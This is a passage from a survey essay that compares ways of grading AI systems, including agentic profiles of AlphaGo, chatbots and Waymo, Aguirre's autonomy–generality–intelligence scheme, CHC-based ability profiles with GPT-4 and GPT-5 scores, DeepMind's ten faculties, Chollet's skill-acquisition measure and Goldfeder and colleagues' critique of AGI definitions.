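*Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, describes this scale as grading both the number and the diversity of tasks. Two systems that master the same number of tasks can therefore be at different levels. Suppose a set of 100 tasks covers ten fields, with ten tasks in each. A system that masters all ten tasks in one field would be at G.2, while one that masters a single task in every field could be at G.3.

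### AlphaGo beside a car and two chatbots

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the four grades together as what they call an agentic profile, without combining them into a total. They drew up profiles for AlphaGo, OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser, and Waymo's self-driving cars.

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
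|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo gets A.3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without supervision, although people start and end the games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer, also gets A.3. ChatGPT-3.5 is one level lower because people have to start each task and check the answers. The Waymo car is one level higher than AlphaGo because it handles real traffic itself, although staff monitor it remotely and sometimes help.

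AlphaGo's autonomy grade seems too high, because playing Go looks like a single automated task, which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define A.1. They may have counted evaluating positions and choosing moves as separate tasks, but then the grade depends on how finely a grader divides up the work. Their autonomy scale also partly measures breadth, because its lower levels differ in how many tasks the system can do alone.

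AlphaGo's efficacy grade is E.1, the lowest for an agent that does more than observe. It acts only on a simulated board and can change only the result of a game. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence what people think and decide, Claude 3.5 Sonnet can also operate other software, and the car moves among other vehicles, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. AlphaGo's efficacy grade is also open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that it has complete mastery of its limited domain, and an agent with comprehensive impact in a simulated environment should get E.3. They chose E.1 because AlphaGo cannot change the rules or structure of the game.

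AlphaGo's goal complexity is GC.2 because it has a single goal, to maximize its chance of winning, but needs a long and complex series of moves to reach it. ChatGPT-3.5 is at GC.3 because it handles a range of complicated requests. The car is at GC.4 since it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also at GC.4 because it coordinates work on several objectives.

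AlphaGo is at G.1 for generality because it only plays Go. The self-driving car is at G.2 because it handles the several tasks involved in driving and navigation, and both chatbots are at G.3. Generality is where the profiles improve most clearly on the grid, which can't show that the car is broader than a Go program and narrower than a chatbot. The other scales help explain why a regulator might worry more about the car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an A.1 system, while an A.4 system may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

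However, none of the four scales measures how well AlphaGo plays. A Go program about as strong as an ordinary club player would have the same goal, simulated board and human helpers, so it would match AlphaGo on the first three scales. Its generality grade would depend on whether club strength counts as "mastery", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set no cut-off. If club strength counts, the two programs have identical profiles. That may not matter to a regulator, since neither program can do much damage, but the profiles cannot identify a superhuman specialist without a fifth scale like DeepMind's performance levels.

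Profiles can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Giving a chatbot tools may raise its efficacy, and adding memory may let it pursue longer goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open the question of when such additions turn one agent into a different agent, but they recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

### Whether five levels of breadth settle the matter

Graders can still disagree about where a specialist belongs on a finer scale. On the grid, they only have to classify a system's breadth as narrow or general. The scale from G.0 to G.5 has five borders between levels, and graders have to decide what counts as one task and what counts as one domain to place a system.

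AlphaZero is hard to place on the generality scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give board games as an example of a task domain at G.2, so its learning program seems to belong there, but each trained network plays only one game and belongs at G.1. The grade also depends on how tasks are divided. Driving is at G.2 because it includes steering, route planning and avoiding obstacles, but someone could call driving one task and put the car at G.1. Someone could also divide Go into openings, local fights and endgames and put AlphaGo at G.2.

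Precise numbers would not help much by themselves, because testers still have to choose the tasks that produce the scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes numerical conditions for five levels of AI, including generality cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Its autonomy requirements show how much the choice of tasks matters. The lowest level, for software that follows fixed scripts, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95, while the next level up requires only 0.5. The first score is for scripted work and the second is for a wider class of bounded tasks, so the more advanced system can have the lower score.

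Still, mistakes matter less on the finer scale. Graders who disagree about whether a car is at G.1 or G.2 at least agree that it is far from general. On the grid, a disagreement about breadth can move a system from Narrow to General and also change its performance level, because the grid has different rules for specialists and general systems. The five levels are therefore more useful for describing how far a specialist's range extends than for setting an exact boundary.

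The extra levels also do little to distinguish the chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at G.3, and neither moves up until it works successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks. "Most" and "successfully" need definitions, just as "most" does in DeepMind's rule for general systems.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, describes AI systems by three properties whose initials spell AGI. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He says current systems may be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope.

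Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He argues that people have this combination and that a machine with it could replace them wholesale. He therefore proposes strict liability for developers of such systems, meaning that they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. More limited and controllable systems would get legal protection, and he wants developers to build powerful tools of that kind instead.

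The scheme works like a test of a system's weakest property. If a, g and n are a system's levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence on a common scale, the system is in the dangerous region only when the smallest of these, min(a, g, n), is above a cut-off. A chess program with little generality would stay outside that region however strong it became. Aguirre doesn't state this formula or set a cut-off, though regulators would need one to decide when strict liability applied. The test would also miss dangers from systems that are high on only two properties, such as a highly autonomous weapon with a single purpose, so those systems would need other rules. Aguirre acknowledges that powerful tools would still be disruptive and need careful management, but considers their risks governable.

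Aguirre classes AlphaFold as narrow because its developers trained it for a particular task and would have to retrain it for a new one. His second test is whether people can predict the scope of a system's behaviour. A top chess program often makes moves that no person could predict, but it will only play chess. AlphaFold may predict a protein shape that surprises biologists, but its users know in advance that it will return a protein shape. A general-purpose system may surprise people even in the kinds of things it can do. Aguirre's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that learned to generate text and acquired many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

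Keep the Future Human lists MuZero as general-purpose in its table of AI types, alongside GPT-4 and Claude. That is hard to reconcile with these tests, and DeepMind's grid counts MuZero's close relative AlphaZero as narrow.

AlphaZero uses the rules of a game to work out what position each move leads to, whereas MuZero has to learn how moves affect the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero converts an image of the Go board or the screen of an Atari video game into an internal representation, from which it predicts how the game will develop and which moves are promising. It then chooses a move using a search like AlphaZero's. This method let MuZero set a new standard on a large collection of Atari games while keeping superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go.

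Aguirre defines a general-purpose system as one that can adapt to various tasks, including some that its developers did not specifically train it for. As with AlphaZero, MuZero's learning program fits that definition, but a MuZero network trained only on chess does not. The network would need retraining to play Go, and its scope is as predictable as that of any other chess program.

Classifying systems by their learning program would make almost all of them general. Aguirre says that for nearly any well-defined task people can do, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to outperform people. That procedure is extremely general, but he does not count all its products as general-purpose AI. He also rejects the argument that language models are narrow because developers train them only to predict words, since the trained models can do many different things. By the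 same standard, a MuZero network that has learned only chess should be narrow. Keep the Future Human describes its categories as points on continuous spectra, so MuZero could be a little more general than AlphaZero, but that would not put it in the same category as GPT-4.

Another gap in Aguirre's table is that it has only one row for narrow AI, although it divides general-purpose systems into those that perform at an average human level, at an expert level and beyond. AlphaFold therefore shares a row with voice assistants such as Siri, which DeepMind's grid puts three levels lower. Aguirre's intelligence property could record the difference, but the table does not use it for narrow systems.

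### Autonomy as a choice

Morris and colleagues can reply that they also grade autonomy, in a separate table of roles, and treat it as a choice people make when they design or use a system. Aguilera Briones also takes the scheme to mean that autonomy does not affect a system's grade for performance and generality.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works even when its abilities and environment stay the same. For example, the same coding agent could ask for permission before each change or finish the whole job before checking with the user. The paper's five levels describe the user's role, from an operator who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who can only watch. According to *Defining AI Agents*, the *Levels of Autonomy* paper concludes that ability tests alone cannot measure autonomy,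 and that testers should look at how much involvement an agent requires from its user.

AlphaGo illustrates this reply. A developer could have it suggest moves to a human player who makes the final choice. It would be just as strong and narrow, but its autonomy would fall below A.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably agree, since they say that one underlying model can have very different profiles in different settings. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to grade. Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, even if nobody has deployed it, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent in a particular setting. Efficacy also depends mostly on the setting, which determines what the agent can reach and control.

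The reply works less well for goal complexity. Developers can forbid an agent to pursue long plans, but changing its permissions can't give it the ability to carry them out. Morris and colleagues could cover this by including long, many-step projects in the task set, and they want a benchmark with complex, open-ended tasks. A system that failed at them would then get a lower general rating, but readers couldn't tell from the rating alone that length was the problem.

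The reply also raises a problem for Aguirre's scheme. If developers can raise a system's autonomy without improving its abilities, a highly intelligent and general system that now works under close supervision could enter his dangerous region as soon as someone stopped supervising it. Regulators would then have to control how people use such a system, or require its makers to build in limits that users cannot remove. The same change would matter much less for AlphaFold, because a version that chose its own proteins and ran all day unsupervised would still only predict protein shapes.

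## Replacing the cell with a profile of abilities

DeepMind's grid and the agent profiles of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not show which abilities a system has. A chatbot that reasons well but remembers little could get the same grades as one with a good memory and weak reasoning. Some researchers would therefore replace the cell with separate scores for a list of mental abilities, usually taken from psychology.

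### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. The paper relies on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of intelligence. Researchers in this tradition give many people many different tests, then infer an underlying ability from each group of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

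The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory and is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, listed sixteen broad abilities in 2009, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and bodily movement because they want to measure only the mind. They also merge some other abilities and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which leaves ten.

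Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the total, divided among smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each. A model earns the 2% for science if it gets the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils take. For common sense, it has to score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and above 80% on one about everyday morality, without searching the internet. A model earns all 3% for writing if its essay gets 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study.

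A model earns aᵢ points, from 0 to 10, on each ability i, and its total is A = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀. Because the points depend on pass marks, exceeding the pass mark adds nothing. A model that knows as much biology as a professor gets the same credit as one that knows as much as a very good school-leaver.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
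| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what other people believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
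| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time, but two graders may reach different totals. The published totals are also old. In August 2026, their website for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, reuses scores from the same table. Neither gives a score for a model released in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and on unfamiliar puzzles suggest that 57% is a poor guide to the best current systems.

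Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would make it like a person with amnesia. Developers can also cover a weakness with a strength. A chatbot that cannot store memories can reread a whole project every time it answers, and one that invents facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

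Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself. An average rewards specialization, he argues, because excellence in one ability can make up for complete failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

Aₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the system's score on ability i as a fraction of full marks, and n is the number of abilities. When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further, and for extremely negative values of p the result is simply the lowest score. A system with full marks on one ability out of ten and zero on the rest gets 10% when p = 1 but only 1% when p = 0.5. Fourati averages Aₚ over the values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. (He started from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.)

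The stricter scores depend partly on the value substituted for zero, which nobody measured. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A single zero makes that mean zero, so Fourati counts every zero as one millionth, and GPT-5 gets 16%. Counting its zero for memory storage as 1% instead would raise the result to about 39%. The published scores are in whole points out of ten, which is far too coarse to show which value is right.

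### DeepMind's ten faculties

DeepMind published its own profile scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. Ryan Burnell led the paper, and his co-authors include Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who all worked on the 2023 grid. Burnell and his co-authors argue that existing attempts to measure progress, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human thinking.

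Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. Speed makes up 10% of the Hendrycks total, but Burnell and colleagues don't list it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware. They still want testers to measure it.

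The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an outside body checks the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system beats on each of the ten faculties, and these percentages make up its profile.

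Nobody has yet published such a profile for a real system. The paper's three profiles are hypothetical. One system has clear weaknesses, one scores above the human median on every faculty, and one beats everyone in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build them.

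Like the grid, the new scheme concerns what a system can do, not how it works, and compares systems with people by percentile, with the 50th and 99th as important markers. It drops the grid's levels, its two columns, and its rule that a general system must reach a cut-off on "most" tasks. To match the typical person in the sample, a system has to beat the median on all ten faculties. Testers can still miss weaknesses within a faculty, because they have to combine the results of many tasks into one score. A system could be very bad at negotiation and still score well on social cognition if it was good enough at everything else under that heading.

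The human baseline has also changed. The grid compares a system's legal work with that of lawyers, while the new sample consists of educated adults in general, few of whom know much law. A system could beat 60% of them on legal knowledge and still be far behind the median lawyer, so scoring above 50% on every faculty does not make a system Competent AGI on the grid.

Morris and colleagues had also wanted tests that resembled valuable real-world work. Burnell and colleagues use tasks that each isolate one faculty, and leave real-world work to separate evaluations. They would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. This settles how to treat tools, which the grid had left open, although they admit that web search would make a test of memory for historical events meaningless.

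### Whether the scores can become one number

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that every way of adding up the ten scores is arbitrary. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings on a single line, with narrow AI below people, AGI level with them and superintelligence above.

They first object that the standard of human-level intelligence shifts. People stopped treating chess as a peak of human intellect once machines had mastered it, for example. They also object that the standard is vague. Someone could list every kind of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible list would give a very different figure. Their third objection is that the standard favours whatever people happen to do well. Some animals can detect electric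 fields in water, but nobody thinks people lack general intelligence because they can't.

The weights behind a single number would not matter if one underlying ability were responsible for performance on every task, because scientists could then measure that ability directly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that people have a collection of specific aptitudes. For example, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, but it is not clear why that skill and solving word puzzles should be parts of the same ability. IQ scores may be a sign of wider abilities in people, but language models can score above the human average without having those abilities.

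Chilson and Schwitzgebel then define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, with no natural way to divide them into kinds or decide how much each kind matters. They conclude that general intelligence has a huge number of dimensions and that any single figure for it depends on someone's choice of which dimensions to include and how to weight them. How much that matters depends on whether the dimensions are correlated, which researchers can measure.

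This is a good argument against any one number being uniquely correct, but it does not make every comparison arbitrary. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the Hendrycks table, so changing the weights could never put GPT-4 ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. An arbitrary figure can also be useful. The inflation rate depends on which basket of goods statisticians choose, but people can still use it as long as they know what is in the basket.

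The argument is also a problem for profiles, because somebody has to decide how to divide intelligence into the ten parts. Hendrycks and colleagues make mathematics a whole ability, worth a tenth of the total. Burnell and colleagues treat it as one type of reasoning and one type of problem solving. A model that improved only at mathematics would therefore look quite different in the two profiles.

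### Strange, jagged and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which is better than people at some things, worse at others, and capable of bizarre mistakes even in its strongest areas. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, an excellent result on one test shows little about a system's other abilities.

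AI researchers more often call this unevenness jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants did much better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used the phrase "jagged intelligence".

Gans, an economist, compares an AI model to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model can answer correctly, and between them it has to guess, which gets riskier as the gap widens. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore run into a model's weak spots more often than they would expect from the average span. Doubling the number of pylons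 cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans.

In Gans's model, scaling up makes AI more reliable but not more even. He proves this for an idealised case and does not test it on real systems. The bridge still illustrates a limit of ten-part profiles. A score of 7 out of 10 for reasoning could belong to a system that is fairly good at every kind of reasoning, or one that is excellent at most kinds and hopeless at the rest.

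Descriptions of jaggedness have changed as models have improved. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could count as "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in many areas but so unreliable that people needed expertise to know where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses the same label for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. He takes AGI to mean matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and he thinks Fable is "almost" there.

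Mollick reports that the remaining jaggedness is harder to describe because it is no longer about simple errors or invented facts. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, in which Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was childish, and some of its readings of the poems ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but it had not noticed any of them itself. This is one user's experience, and Mollick wonders whether some of the problems came from his own instructions or were differences in taste. Burnell and colleagues would place noticing one's own mistakes under metacognition, for which good tests are scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such category, so a chatbot could in principle get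 full marks on their test and still need a user to point out problems like these.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems with this mixture of abilities "savant" systems. The term comes from savant syndrome, a concept that many autistic people find problematic. Schneider applies it to chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and contrasts them with the calculator-like intelligence of chess and Go programs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise describe savant systems as more general than typical narrow AI. AlphaFold, a superhuman specialist, would fit their definition only if being unable to attempt a task counted as doing it worse than people.

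Schneider's main point is that superintelligence may catch people off guard if they expect humanlike AI to come first. Chatbots already do some things far better than people, so they would have to get worse at those things to become indistinguishable from a normal adult.

### AlphaFold's profile

AlphaFold cannot read an exam question, take in a picture, listen to a tune or recall yesterday's conversation, so it would score 0 on all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, the same as a program that did nothing. These scores would be zeros rather than blanks because Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system can do the tasks.

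The ability to predict protein structures would add almost nothing to a system's score, even if the system could sit the exams. The closest part of the battery is science, where school-level exams are enough for the full 2%. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory includes domain-specific knowledge, which would cover a biochemist's expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues link it to their general knowledge score, but they test only things that most well-educated people have come across. GPT-5 already has the full 2% for science, so if OpenAI connected it to AlphaFold, it could predict protein structures better than any person and its total would still be 57%.

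DeepMind's scheme has slightly more room for AlphaFold:

| Faculty | Closest thing AlphaFold does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in a string of letters that stand for amino acids |
| Generation | Gives out atomic positions, but no text, speech or actions |
| Learning | Learned during training, but does not learn from its users |
| Memory | Absorbed regularities about proteins, but cannot answer questions about them |
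| Metacognition | Estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is |
| Problem solving | Predicts protein structures |
| Attention, reasoning, executive functions, social cognition | Nothing that the tests would be likely to detect |

Structure prediction could count as spatial problem solving, which Burnell and colleagues describe as reasoning about the positions and movements of objects. It could also count as knowledge discovery, which includes finding new solutions to scientific questions. Either way, its share of the marks would be tiny. Burnell and colleagues list five main kinds of problem solving. If testers weighted all five equally and made structure prediction one of ten tasks under knowledge discovery, AlphaFold's reward for perfect predictions would be 2% of the marks for problem solving, which is one of ten faculties.

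The human baseline would not help much in comparing programs that predict protein structure. Hardly any adults with a secondary education can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, so AlphaFold 2 and the next best program at CASP14 would both beat nearly all of them, even though the second program's typical error was almost three times as large.

Both teams could reply that this is the right result, because they want to know how close a system comes to the breadth of human thinking, and AlphaFold has almost none of it. Aguilera Briones rates definitions based on intelligence testing highly for generality, because psychologists fixed the domains before anyone tested a system. A system therefore cannot pass by excelling at a few favourable tasks. He adds that only the list of domains is independent in this way, since AI researchers chose the tests and the weights.

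Hendrycks and colleagues also say they are measuring human-level AI, not specialised know-how. They define several dangerous kinds of AI separately, including systems that could create a pandemic pathogen or attack power grids, and note that some could arrive before AGI. Burnell and colleagues say a cognitive profile cannot replace testing a system on the work people will use it for.

This is a fair defence of the scores, but it means that they are not enough on their own to judge a specialist. A regulator who saw only AlphaFold's profile could not tell that it does anything better than people, and the profile of a specialist that designed toxins would look just as harmless. The grid at least puts AlphaFold at the top of the Narrow column.

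Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers, and that future versions of the taxonomy will need to include them. Protein structure prediction is an obvious candidate. But if they added an entry for every task at which some program beats people, they would also have to include chess, Go and long multiplication, and the taxonomy would no longer be a list of human abilities.

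## Grading how fast a system learns instead of how much it can do

The grid, the agent profiles and the ability profiles describe what a finished system can do, but not how much training it needed. Suppose two chatbots pass the same 60 of 100 tasks, but one learned from a thousandth as much text. DeepMind's grid puts both in the same cell. The AI researcher François Chollet would call the one that needed less text more intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that intelligence is the ability to turn limited knowledge and experience into new skills.

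### How developers buy skill

Playing chess well is a sign of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can supply the skill through built-in knowledge or training data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on built-in knowledge. Chollet says that neither the program nor what its developers had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

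In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet shows how a system can perform well through data alone. He describes a program that stores each situation it has seen with a suitable response, then handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. The program has almost no ability to generalise, yet with enough examples it could master any video game, because a game can supply unlimited examples. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

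Stockfish's developers have used both methods, relying first on experts' knowledge and later on training data.

Chollet argues that a longer list of tasks does not solve the problem if developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one. This objection applies to the grid's generality scale as well as its performance scale. Morris and colleagues partly address it by asking for a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks.

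### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet therefore grades systems by how far they can go beyond the situations they have already met.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after many examples | A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
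| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People, and possibly some other species |

He also counts the developers' knowledge as part of what the system starts with. If an engineer studies a type of IQ puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the program will solve new puzzles of that type, but the engineer worked out how to solve them. A convincing test has to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

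In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached broad generalisation. That judgement looks out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles in fewer actions than the median person. AlphaFold 2 still fits local generalisation, because the proteins at CASP14 were new to it but the task was the one it had trained for.

### The definition as a formula

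Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks demand. He distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. In AlphaZero's case, the learning program is the intelligent system, and the network it trains for chess is a skill program.

Suppose the system has to reach a skill level θ on each task. With his symbols slightly simplified, its intelligence is

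I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (B + E) ]

Here ω is the value the evaluator assigns to the task. The sum runs over every course of training C that would bring the system to the required level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The other three quantities compare lengths of computer programs. B is the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains before training. E is the amount of relevant new information the system receives during training, as a multiple of the solution's length. G runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution is missing from the shortest program that got everything right in training.

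Two hypothetical learners always reach the required level on a task with G = 0.5, and both start with B = 0.2. The first learns relevant information as soon as it appears, so E = 0.8 and the fraction is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The second has to receive the same information several times before learning it, so E = 2.8 and the fraction is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Both end up equally skilled, but the second gets a third as much credit.

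Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and suggests developers could aim for an approximation. He also proposed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the ancestor of ARC-AGI-3. It had 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, each with about three worked examples, and he kept 200 of the puzzles private. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and small numbers can be compared.

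Chollet wrote that nobody should use a test like ARC on systems that start with much more knowledge than it assumes. Today's language models probably do, after training on vast amounts of text. A high ARC score is good evidence that a model can deal with something new, but weak evidence of how efficiently it gained that ability.

### What the definition does to specialists

The finished AlphaFold 2 network and the current Stockfish are skill programs, so by this definition they have no intelligence, however well they perform. Any intelligence would be in the procedures that produced them, and AlphaFold 2's procedure covered only one task.

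Chollet does not discuss AlphaFold. Its skill is less clearly the result of unlimited training data or built-in knowledge than a chess engine's, because DeepMind could not generate real protein structures at will, as it could games of chess. But AlphaFold's designers did build in a good deal of knowledge about proteins.

He accepts that task performance is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A biologist choosing between AlphaFold 2 and the runner-up at CASP14 needs to know each system's error in ångströms, not which one learned more efficiently.

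### People as specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also want to grade learning, but they object to the word "general". One of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had already told an audience in Paris that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence.

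Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because they judge generality by the things people can do. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, but survival didn't require chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good by human standards, but a programmer can fairly easily write software that beats him. Other animals do some things better than people, such as finding their way by echoes.

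The example of Carlsen shows that people lack depth at chess, which is different from lacking breadth. He can still play chess, write a letter and learn to cook. People look narrow only if the threshold for each task is the level of the best machine. Chollet has a better example of narrowness. People quickly find a nearly optimal short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. The two problems look alike, but only the first resembles finding one's way around.

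### A map of definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to learn tasks or already be able to do them, and by which tasks count. Those tasks can be anything, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition has the widest scope, covering every task that a computer could in principle simulate. OpenAI's definition, which covers economically valuable work, is among the narrowest.

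They then require a definition to be feasible, consistent with its own claim to generality, and possible to assess. They find a fault in every definition they examine.

| Definition of AGI, in brief | Main fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult | Inconsistent, because human thinking is not general |
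| Hassabis: able to do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Inconsistent, because it leaves out physical and non-human tasks |
| Chollet: efficient at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks | Inconsistent, because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| Morris and colleagues: broad range, at or above human level | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because there are too many environments |
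| OpenAI: better than people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The table also includes OpenAI's wording a second time and wrongly credits it to Morris and colleagues, who only reviewed it.

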